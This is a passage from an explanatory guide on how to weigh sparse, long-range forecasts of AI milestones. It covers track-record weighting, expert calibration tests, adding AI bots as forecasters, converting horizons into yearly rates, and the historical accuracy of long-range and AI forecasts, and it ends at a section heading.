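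*Kairosis* (2024) automates the second check. It uses a statistical test to estimate when the pattern of forecasts changed and gives most weight to those made since. Its test set was 650 Metaculus questions. A dozen forecasts are too few for a method like this, but a reader can do something similar by identifying the last event that should have changed people's minds and looking at the forecasts made since.

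### Weighting by track record

Track-record weighting gives more weight to people who have been accurate before. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes how the Good Judgment Project combined past accuracy with how often a person updates, each rescaled to run from 0.1 to 1.0. If the two are simply multiplied, someone at the top of both scales counts 100 times as much as someone at the bottom of both. The method then recalibrates the weighted average, which is a form of extremizing.

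The accuracy measure can't be used until at least one of a person's questions has resolved. In a new crowd, the only evidence of who forecasts well is therefore how often each person updates. Readers of a sparse question usually have only this evidence too.

Metaculus had its own version, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a model to calibrate and weight each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a wider gap across all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, and notes that the gap can be larger in some categories, including AI. Metaculus retired the method in November 2024, and its record now appears only in a tool for comparing aggregates.

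This small gain may not come from identifying skilled forecasters. The Metaculus Prediction also extremized its forecasts, and in Sevilla's test it did no better than an extremized geometric mean of odds that ignored track records. Simon M found in 2021 that weighting forecasters by track record beat weighting by recency alone, but that the Metaculus Prediction had done worse than simpler methods on the most recent questions.

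Statisticians call this the forecast combination puzzle. The best weights would beat equal weights, but weights estimated from limited data contain errors that often reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it. A site with years of records on thousands of people gained between 0.001 and 0.005 from weighting. A reader with 12 forecasters and few records should expect less.

### Small groups of top forecasters

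A reader could instead use only the crowd's best forecasters. A Metaculus employee tested this on yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters. For each question, the employee ranked users by their reputation before the question opened, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and compared their recency-weighted median with that of everyone else.

The whole crowd was almost always more accurate than its top forecasters alone. When the top forecasters were compared with the rest of the crowd, the top five never did better on average, and the top ten did better only on questions with fewer forecasters. Groups of 20 or more top forecasters reliably beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no group did so on average on questions with more than 200. Removing the 5 to 30 users with the worst reputations made the Community Prediction slightly worse.

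The reputation score may partly explain this. It compared each user's points with other users', and people who joined a question late usually earned fewer points. New users also started below average, so removing the "worst" forecasters may mostly have removed newcomers. Small groups' forecasts become outdated faster. Ten excellent forecasters who spend one afternoon on a question may be more accurate than a crowd of 200 that day but less accurate over the following two years.

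In 2014, Albert Mannes and colleagues found that small groups chosen for past accuracy slightly outperformed whole crowds across 90 data sets. They measured error as the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which can reward people for exaggerating their confidence, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

All the Metaculus questions in this comparison had more forecasters than a sparse question does. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) is a closer match because it used only the first 30 forecasts on each question. It scored the written explanations on several measures of quality and kept the 20 or 10 forecasts with the highest-scoring explanations. Few of these selections beat the median of all 30. Reading explanations still helps to find mistakes and copied forecasts, but how well they are argued is a weak reason to discard two-thirds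 of the forecasts.

### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied volunteers in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In the first season, 326 people who made at least five forecasts answered questions on world politics and economics between March and November 2018. The 188 questions were open for 68 days on average, and the average participant answered about 14 of them.

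The researchers split the questions into the first 94 to resolve and the remaining 94, and checked whether the same people did well in both halves. Three ways of scoring skill gave correlations of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.36, where 1 would mean that the ranking stayed the same. Squared, these correlations mean that accuracy in one half explained only 13% to 16% of the variation between people in the other, so skill does last, but a short record measures it poorly.

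Forecasting gets easier as a question nears its end, so two of the three scoring methods adjusted for timing. Without that adjustment, someone who always answers in the last week will look better than someone who always answers in the first. For AI milestones that stay open for a decade, a raw average score would mostly reflect when people forecast.

Before the season, participants took tests of reasoning and numeracy, questionnaires on open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking, and a quiz on current affairs. Together with age, gender and education, their scores accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Skill was most strongly linked to scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of word problems with tempting wrong answers. Himmelstein and colleagues found that such traits are useful when forecasters have a short track record, and that past performance becomes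 the better predictor as the record grows. Weighting forecasters by both traits and past performance improved the combined forecasts.

### What ten good results are worth

Luck can strongly affect a short forecasting record, as scores from Metaculus's professional forecasters show. Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same questions, with 0 as the average. In spring 2026 the best professional averaged 25.3 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 18.9 to 31.7. That implies that this forecaster's score on a single question is typically about 32 points above or below their average. Over ten questions, the same person could easily average anywhere from 2 to 48.

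Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling an observed score towards the average:

estimated skill = observed average × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of resolved questions, and k is the squared ratio of the luck in one question to the spread of true skill. If true skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, k = (32/10)² ≈ 10. If it is 5 points, k ≈ 41. The table applies this to someone who has averaged 20 points, close to a Pro's score.

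| Resolved questions | Estimated skill if people differ a lot (10 points) | If they differ less (5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 14.2 |

The first column of estimates fits an open pool of volunteers. With about seven questions per person in each half, it implies a correlation of about 0.4 between halves, close to what Himmelstein and colleagues found. The second column is probably more accurate for obscure milestone questions, which tend to attract experienced forecasters of similar ability.

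Suppose ten people answer a question, and one of them has had half the squared error of the others over ten resolved questions. A standard rule for forecasters with independent errors weights each person by one divided by their expected squared error. If the record is taken at face value, this person gets twice the weight of each of the others, and their share of the total rises from 10% to 18%. With the second column's figures, though, ten questions justify believing only about a fifth of the observed advantage. This person's expected error is then 10% lower than the others', which gives them 1.11 times the weight of each of the others and a share of 11%. With the first column's figures, the share would be about 13%.

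This assumes that the ten resolved questions tested the skill required for the milestone question. People do well on short-term political questions by following the news closely, knowing how often governments do what they announce, and noticing when a deadline is too tight. A forecast about the first system to do most office work depends more on beliefs about how AI develops, and nobody has had repeated feedback on those. If the correlation between skill on the two kinds of question were 0.5, the expected advantage would halve again, and the person's share would be about 10.5%. Nobody has a good estimate of that correlation, because too few long-run questions have resolved.

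A forecaster's record on AI questions, if there is one, is better evidence of how well they forecast AI milestones than their record on other topics. Ten resolved forecasts of benchmark scores and release dates are more informative than 30 on elections.

### Testing experts who have no record

Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives each expert a track record in an afternoon. Before the real questions, each expert answers about ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

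The method gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by being vague. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, usually set to zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

Suppose an expert answers ten test questions. One true value falls below the expert's low value, four fall between the low value and the median, five fall between the median and the high value, and none falls above the high value. The expert's calibration score is 0.68. A second expert's counts are two, three, three and two, so four true values lie outside the stated ranges when about one should, and the score is 0.10. If the two experts are equally informative, the first gets almost seven times the weight of the second.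 An expert with six true values outside the ranges, three below and three above, would score about 0.002, and most organisers would ignore that expert.

Those weights are much steeper than shrinkage would justify for ten political forecasts. One reason is that each test answer checks a whole range, not just one probability, so severe overconfidence shows up quickly. Still, with only ten questions, the score can change a lot if two answers go the other way.

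Himmelstein and colleagues adapted the idea in a current-affairs quiz of 50 true/false items, where people also rated their confidence in each answer. About 39% were overconfident and 20% underconfident. The quiz was a poor instrument, though, because its items correlated only weakly with each other (a reliability of 0.44, where 0.7 is usually considered acceptable).

For a panel of three AI experts, Cooke's method is probably the best available. An organiser could test the experts by asking about benchmark results that developers have measured but not yet published, or the cost of training particular models. This would reveal an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. It wouldn't show who is right about AI in 2035, because an expert can know today's numbers well and still have a bad theory of what comes next.

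### AI systems as extra forecasters

When few people have forecast a question, a reader can also add forecasts from AI systems. Metaculus measures how accurate these systems are by comparing a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots, which it selects using questions the Pros don't answer. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Period | Bot team's score against the Pros | Were the Pros clearly ahead? |
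|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

As late as mid-2025, Metaculus saw no clear improvement by bots. By spring 2026, the gap between professional forecasters and bots had nearly closed (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

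Other evidence supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI models with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test, announced in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that "parity" here means statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. On 20 August, a bot was leading Metaculus's summer cup, which is open to people and machines.

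These tests cover questions that resolve within months. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026. Like the human records, the tests are only indirect evidence about milestones many years away.

### Whether adding AI forecasts helps

AI forecasts add less information than their number suggests because AI systems make similar errors. The errors of Spiro's three chatbots had an average correlation of 0.77, though those of bots with different designs and news sources may be less correlated. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros each outscored every bot, yet the two teams' scores were almost equal. Pooling therefore helped the bots more, which suggests they had more individual error to cancel.

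Adding more bots to a pool soon stopped helping. According to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team that spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The maker of the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring contest included Grok because its errors were less similar to the other models' errors.

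An AI system can improve a crowd's forecast even if it is less accurate than the crowd. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* found that averaging its system's forecasts with the human crowd's gave a better Brier score than either alone. How much this helps depends on how much the AI's errors differ from the crowd's.

Suppose three people and three AI systems are equally accurate. The people's errors correlate at 0.3 with each other and with the AI systems' errors, while the AI systems' errors correlate at 0.77 with each other. The three people count as 1.9 independent forecasters. Adding each AI system as a separate member raises this to only 2.0, because half of the pool then makes similar errors. Averaging the AI systems first and adding the result as one member raises it to 2.1.

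Adding AI forecasts to human ones no longer helps if the human forecasters have already consulted the same models. If their errors correlate at 0.6 with those of the AI systems, adding the pooled AI forecast as an equal member lowers the effective number of independent forecasts to 1.7. When a question has few forecasts, the comments sometimes show whether forecasters relied on a chatbot. Metaculus also marks any aggregate that includes bots, so a reader can avoid counting them twice.

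A reasonable approach is to ask two to four strong models from different developers, give them the full resolution criteria and access to current news, pool their answers, and count the result as one forecaster. If the human forecasters are anonymous and have given no reasons, the AI forecast could count as two forecasters. Access to news matters especially for questions about AI, because a model's training data ends before its release and the field may have changed since then.

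### Apply the weights

The five forecasts of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% from the pooling example show which of these adjustments matter most. Each row has one change from an equally weighted geometric mean of odds.

| Change | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| The person who said 40% has ten good results, after shrinkage (weight 1.11) | 6.0% |
| The same record taken at face value (weight 2) | 8.3% |
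| A pooled AI forecast of 15% joins as a sixth member | 6.7% |
| The 1% and 2% forecasts are two years old and count half | 8.0% |
| The 1% and 2% forecasts are two years old and are left out | 13.6% |

Leaving out two stale forecasts more than doubles the result, while weighting forecasters by their properly shrunk track records barely changes it. A reader with limited time should therefore check dates before track records.

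Whether to halve an old forecast's weight or drop it depends on what has happened since. If an event has clearly changed the odds, readers should drop forecasts made before it, because they reflect outdated conditions. For a question about a famous conjecture, such an event could be AI systems starting to solve important open mathematical problems. If there has been no relevant news, a two-year-old forecast may only need adjusting for the shorter time left. Readers should choose the cutoff date before looking at the numbers, so that they don't pick one that excludes the forecasts they disagree with.

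## Allow for a long horizon

Even a recent forecast from a capable forecaster is less useful the further away the event is. It is hard to say how much less, because few people have scored forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The best evidence concerns national borders, nuclear weapons and older technologies.

### Why distance weakens a forecast

More can change in ten years than in one, and a single change can upset many forecasts at once. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon gives the example of the pandemic, which would have affected many predictions made in 2015, whatever their topic. Someone who makes hundreds of ten-year forecasts today therefore has fewer independent tests than it seems. They also have to wait ten years for the results, and if they draw the wrong lesson, it may take another ten to find out.

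Forecasters also have less reason to return to a question that won't resolve for years, and few of them update often anyway. On PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, one person made 34% of the 9,230 updates that Dillon counted, and three people made 51%.

### Turn a long-range probability into a yearly rate

A probability for a long period is easier to judge as a chance per year. If an event has the same chance r in every year until it happens, the chance that it happens within T years is:

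chance within T years = 1 − (1 − r)^T

Here (1 − r)^T is the chance that it fails to happen T years in a row. To go the other way from a long-range probability p:

yearly rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

A 30% chance within ten years is about 3.5% a year (1 − 0.7^0.1), which gives 7% within two years. Dividing 30% by ten gives 3% a year, which is slightly too low. The error grows with the probability, as the last row of the table shows.

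| Chance within 10 years | Per year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 23% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 16% | 59% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 13% | 29% | 82% |
| 90% | 21% | 37% | 68% | 99.7% |

### Check whether a crowd's dates fit together

When a crowd has given probabilities for several dates, a reader can work out the yearly rate it implies between each pair:

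rate between two dates = 1 − ((1 − later probability) / (1 − earlier probability))^(1/years between them)

Applied to two AGI forecasts from this summer, the formula gives these rates:

| Crowd | Period | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 to March 2028 | 16% |
| | March 2028 to November 2030 | 14% |
| | November 2030 to October 2036 | 11% |
| LEAP experts, AGI | 2026 to 2039 | 1.7% |
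| | 2039 to 2050 | 2.6% |
| | 2050 to 2065 | 2.7% |

Both sets of rates are internally consistent. The Metaculus rate falls, as one would expect from a crowd that disagrees. Suppose half the forecasters think an event has a 1% chance each year and the other half think 10%. Their average for the first year is 5.5%. If ten years pass without the event, the 1% camp looks more likely to be right, and an average weighted accordingly is 3.5% for the eleventh year. The LEAP experts' rate rises, which makes sense if they think the technology needs time to mature.

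A rate that drops sharply and then recovers is more suspicious. Suppose that at the end of 2026, forecasts on three separate questions give a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 22% by 2031 and 50% by 2036. The implied rates are 10.6% a year, then 0.8%, then 8.5%. Unless something specific would block progress from 2029 to 2031, the most likely explanation is that different people answered the three questions, or answered them at different times. A reader can take the question with the most recent forecasts and derive the other probabilities from it. If a later date has a lower probability than an earlier one, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

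### When a constant rate is the wrong assumption

A constant rate suits events that could happen at any time, such as an earthquake, but fits badly when a capability is improving along a trend towards a threshold. Suppose the best score on a test is 32 points short of the target and rises by about eight points a year. Success is very unlikely in the first two years and most likely around the fourth. A forecaster might reasonably give it a 90% chance within six years, but a constant rate would then imply a 54% chance within two.

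The same problem affects milestones with no score to track, such as proving a famous conjecture, if each new generation of AI systems has a better chance than the last. Suppose the yearly rate doubles every two years. A 30% chance within ten years then implies only about a 1% chance within the first two, compared with 7% if the rate were constant. If nothing has happened after eight years, the chance in the last two is about 17%.

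The rate can also fall, because if several strong systems try a problem and fail, it is probably harder than people thought. When it isn't clear which way the rate is moving, a reader can convert the forecast under both a constant and a rising rate and use the range. Here that range is 1% to 7%, so a ten-year forecast gives little information about the next two years.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

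In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead to learn how accurate such forecasts are. He found no large, varied collection that supported firm conclusions.

Many old forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization" by 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or several common ones. Other forecasts were precise, but the data to check them no longer existed in the right form. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but researchers could find counts only for other years.

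Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Hardly anyone recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend, would have predicted at the time, so it is hard to tell which forecasts were difficult. The organisers of the best-known exercises do not seem to have gone back to check the results, which suggests that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

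### Forecasts of world politics up to 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities on precisely worded questions in 1988 and 1997. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, about as few as on many AI milestone questions. They estimated the chances that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if the topic was central to their professional work. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those for always giving the base rate, meaning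 the share of events that happened by each date, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
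| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecast errors grew with the time horizon on both nuclear weapons and borders, but 2.5 times as fast on borders. The nuclear experts still had skill at 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest. Border experts did no better than non-experts. Their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth lower at 25.

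Averaging helped at every horizon and helped most at 25 years, which is encouraging if you have only a few long-range forecasts. A more elaborate method that assumes forecasters have different information was best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25, perhaps because most of the disagreement at that range was noise. That is another reason not to extremize a distant forecast.

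Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether each person's forecasts for different dates were consistent. They calculated what the five-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years at a constant rate, and compared that with the person's own numbers. A 10% chance within five years, for example, implies 41% within 25. People's forecasts differed from the implied values by an average of 8 percentage points. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little.

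The 23 non-experts of 1997 showed a similar pattern on nuclear war. They gave it an average chance of 13% within ten years and 18% within 25, which is 1.4% a year for the first decade and 0.4% a year after that. Disagreement within the group may explain part of the drop. The 11 experts gave 5% and 11%, so their yearly rate was nearly steady, at 0.5% and then 0.4%.

The study had weaknesses. Forecasters had about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons, so the experts' success rests on three countries. One different event could also have reversed a ranking. Because no nuclear war happened, the experts scored better than the non-experts on that question (0.01 to 0.06, where lower is better). If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse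 (0.85 to 0.73).

For AI, the study's choice of questions matters most. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly and acknowledged that this made the forecasters' task easier. The study shows that a small group can predict events 25 years ahead when the main causes, such as a country's weapons programme and its enemies, persist. AI milestones depend on causes that change much faster.

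### What happened beyond one year on forecasting sites

Dillon examined 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts and the Metaculus Community Prediction on 798 resolved yes/no questions. On Metaculus, forecasts less than a year ahead were very well calibrated, but beyond a year, events happened less often than the crowd predicted. PredictionBook forecasts had the same bias, and it grew with the horizon.

Brier scores alone would not have shown this. On PredictionBook, they improved with distance, from 0.162 for forecasts under a year to 0.140 for those over five years, probably because the long-range questions were easier. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* separated the effects of time to resolution and question difficulty on both sites. Forecasts on any given question were more accurate closer to resolution, but questions with long horizons were not clearly harder than those with short ones.

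Dillon suggests that people neglect base rates. Most questions ask whether something will happen, and over a long period a plausible story can make a low probability feel wrong. He fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data, and for horizons over five years it was:

corrected forecast = 0.86 × forecast − 0.11

This correction turns 80% into 58% and 50% into 32%. Dillon advised against relying on it, since the corrected long-range forecasts were still poorly calibrated on the other half of the data. It also gives a negative probability for any forecast below about 13%, so it is useless for rare milestones. The data are from 2021 or earlier, when few Metaculus questions with horizons over two years had resolved, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

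### How past technology forecasts fared

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true.

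About 45% of the forecasts passed. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to falling costs and rising capabilities in computing that were already visible in 1967. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

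Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers a more lenient reading, that they gave most items a 65% to 90% chance. He rejects it because the book separately lists "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour (83%), so the items on the main list must have had higher odds than that. They were overconfident on either reading.

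Two later studies found very different success rates. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found about 76% accuracy. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than those about physical effects, much as in Albright's results. Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date, and about 37% passed. In their study, forecasts with shorter horizons and those that used quantitative methods were more accurate. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had described their method in a longer report in 2012.

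The scoring rule explains some of the difference. The follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned from Mullins in 2018 treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985, but it was scored as 13 years off because they were already in place in 1972.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports how Arb Research, a consultancy he commissioned, scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were chosen because they were famous for their stories, not for predicting correctly. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and labelled each prediction it found correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones.

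| Writer | All predictions | About technology alone | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

If the ambiguous predictions counted as wrong, Asimov's score would fall from 44% to 35%. Many predictions had no date, and Arb gave those the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, thinks the overall record is respectable for casual guesses. The main difficulty is that nobody knows what a good score would be, since getting half right is impressive only if the predictions were bold.

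Karnofsky also cites two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Of his predictions for 2009, about as many were true as false, counting partly true and partly false ones. Of those for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true.

### Which way the errors ran

Most of these errors seem to come from being too optimistic about speed. A Scientific American review of Asimov's 1964 predictions concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. This may seem like a reason to push every date for an AI milestone later.

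But a list of things that will happen by 2000 can be wrong only about things that happen later or never. If an innovation arrives in 1975, the forecast is correct, even if the forecasters expected it in 1999. Fye and colleagues measured errors in both directions and found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

Forecasts of energy costs mostly erred in the opposite direction. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from simple models, which extended past trends in cost over time or as more of the technology was installed. The models came closer, and the experts' ranges were much too narrow. Both almost always underestimated how far costs would fall. By contrast, most forecasts of total US energy use in 2000 were too high. Berkeley Lab researchers concluded that forecasters between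 1950 and 1980 had underestimated the importance of surprises.

So there is no general rule for correcting dates. The evidence better supports lowering the probability on a "will this happen by 2035?" question than moving a median date later, because forecasters in both Dillon's data and the old lists expected more events than happened. Where a measurable trend leads to the milestone, the trend is a better guide than either correction. For any forecast of a date or quantity, the range should usually be wider than the forecasters made it.

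### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

People have little reason to work hard on a forecast if nobody will score it for 20 years. Reciprocal scoring gives them a reason now by asking two separate groups the same question and rewarding each group's members for predicting the other group's median. If people expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their best strategy is to look for it too. The XPT used this method for its long-run questions. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021, tested it on questions with checkable answers and found that it worked about as well as scoring people against the outcomes.

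Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement rather than accuracy, though. Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a 5% chance but expects the other group to say 20%. Their best answer is 20%, so the result loses whatever they knew. An organiser can avoid this by also asking for the forecaster's own belief, but the reward doesn't apply to that answer. If both groups share a mistake about how fast AI will advance, each will correctly predict the other's mistake and score perfectly. The method also needs enough people for two groups. With a dozen forecasters, each person would be predicting the median of six people, which one unusual member could shift.

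### Short-run questions as indicators

Another remedy is to find an indicator, an earlier event that bears on the long-run question. The next step is to estimate how likely the indicator is if the long-run event will happen, and how likely it is if the long-run event won't.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035. The reader uses as an indicator whether AI can reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and gives this a 70% chance if the 2035 forecast comes true and 40% if it doesn't. The indicator's overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%. If it happens, the probability of the 2035 forecast rises to 0.14 / 0.46 = 30%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.54 = 11%.

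An indicator that is almost certain to happen is much less informative. Suppose its chance is 95% if the long-run answer is yes and 90% if it is no. Its success would raise the long-run forecast from 20% to only 21%. Its failure would lower the forecast to 11%, but there is just a 9% chance of that. The most useful indicators are uncertain, and their chances differ greatly between the two long-run answers.

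Indicators also let the reader compare forecasters early. If two people disagree about 2035 and their views imply different results for 2028, the reader will know in 2028 whose view did better. Tetlock and colleagues' results offer some support for comparing them early. The nuclear experts were already ahead at five years and stayed ahead at 25, while the border experts were never ahead.

The weak point is the link between the indicator and the outcome. Dillon notes that using intermediate milestones replaces the original forecasting problem with that of judging which milestones predict the outcome and how well. The estimates of 70% and 40% are untested judgments about the long run. A developer can also break the link by training a system specifically for the indicator, so a group of indicators that measure different abilities is safer than one.

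### Why long-dated market prices drift

Money in a prediction market usually stays there until the question resolves or the trader sells. Over several years, the interest that money could have earned elsewhere can exceed the profit from correcting a wrong price.

Suppose an event four years away has a 1% chance, but the market price is 10%. A trader can buy No for 90 cents and will almost certainly receive a dollar in four years. At 4% interest, though, 90 cents in a savings account would grow to $1.05. Buying No makes sense only if it costs less than about 85 cents, so a price of up to 15% can persist even if every informed trader knows it is wrong.

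More generally, if an event has probability p and the interest rate is i, nobody gains by trading at a price between these two limits:

lowest price = p / (1 + i)^T

highest price = 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + i)^T

| True probability | Question resolves in 1 year | In 4 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% to 4.8% | 0.9% to 15% | 0.7% to 33% |
| 10% | 9.6% to 13% | 8.5% to 23% | 6.8% to 39% |
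| 50% | 48% to 52% | 43% to 57% | 34% to 66% |

Forecasts of unlikely events have much more room to be too high than too low. A few enthusiasts can buy Yes cheaply, and sceptics have little reason to bet against them. Dillon decided against using data from PredictIt, a US political betting site, for a related reason. Most of its questions lasting over a year asked whether a particular person would run for president, and many had low prices that he thought were heavily affected by market distortions.

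The table assumes that traders hold their shares until the market resolves and earn no interest on them. Fees make the range wider. It is narrower if the platform pays interest on open bets, or if traders expect the price to correct soon and let them sell early.

A reader can also use the price to work out what probabilities informed traders might believe. With 4% interest, a price of 50% on a question four years away is consistent with any probability from 42% to 58%. A price of 12% is consistent with anything from 0% to 14%, so it is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

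## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Forecasts on AI questions that have already resolved are a closer test of AI forecasting than forecasts about national borders or lists of inventions from the 1960s. Most of these questions concern benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and most came due within about three years. None of them is about when general AI will arrive, so they are indirect evidence about the forecasts that matter most.

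### Metaculus's AI questions up to 2023

In March 2023, an analyst calculated that Metaculus's Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on a set of AI questions. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so the analyst called the forecasts close to chance. Metaculus replied that the set was only a small part of its AI questions, and scored all 152 that had resolved. It also scored the Metaculus Prediction, a weighted and extremized aggregate that it has since retired.

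| Method | Brier score on 64 yes/no questions | CRPS on 88 questions about dates or quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Community Prediction had 17% less error than an uninformed guess on yes/no questions, and 44% less on questions with a range of possible answers. The uninformed guess is 50% on a yes/no question and spreads probability evenly over the allowed range on the others. For the range questions, Metaculus rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1 and measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Someone who names a single value and misses by 9.6% of the range would get a CRPS of 0.096.

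Metaculus also argued that a score near 0.25 doesn't prove ignorance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who assigns a probability p to an event can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.207 for a forecast of 71% and 0.237 for one of 61%. So even good forecasters can expect poor scores on uncertain questions. To see how much luck matters, Metaculus repeatedly simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd answering the 64 questions. The crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

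The record is compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out poor calibration. The simulation also treated the outcomes as independent, but AI results often share causes, so luck probably matters more than it did in the simulation.

"Close to chance" was too harsh, but a 17% improvement on always saying 50% isn't much. Open Philanthropy (2023), which reviewed the exchange, noted that the AI scores were still worse than the site's average. Metaculus's method also overstates how accurate the crowd was at long range, because it averaged each question's score over the whole time the question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer may have been nearly clear. Many of the questions were about funding, laws, export bans or the popularity of research fields, not what AI can do. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy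 on any specific AI question.

The Metaculus Prediction beat the Community Prediction on yes/no questions but not on questions about dates and quantities, where it also had a worse log score. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and that extremizing, which pushes forecasts further toward the extremes, made this worse. This is a reason not to narrow the range of dates when only a few people have forecast when a milestone will happen.

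### The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned

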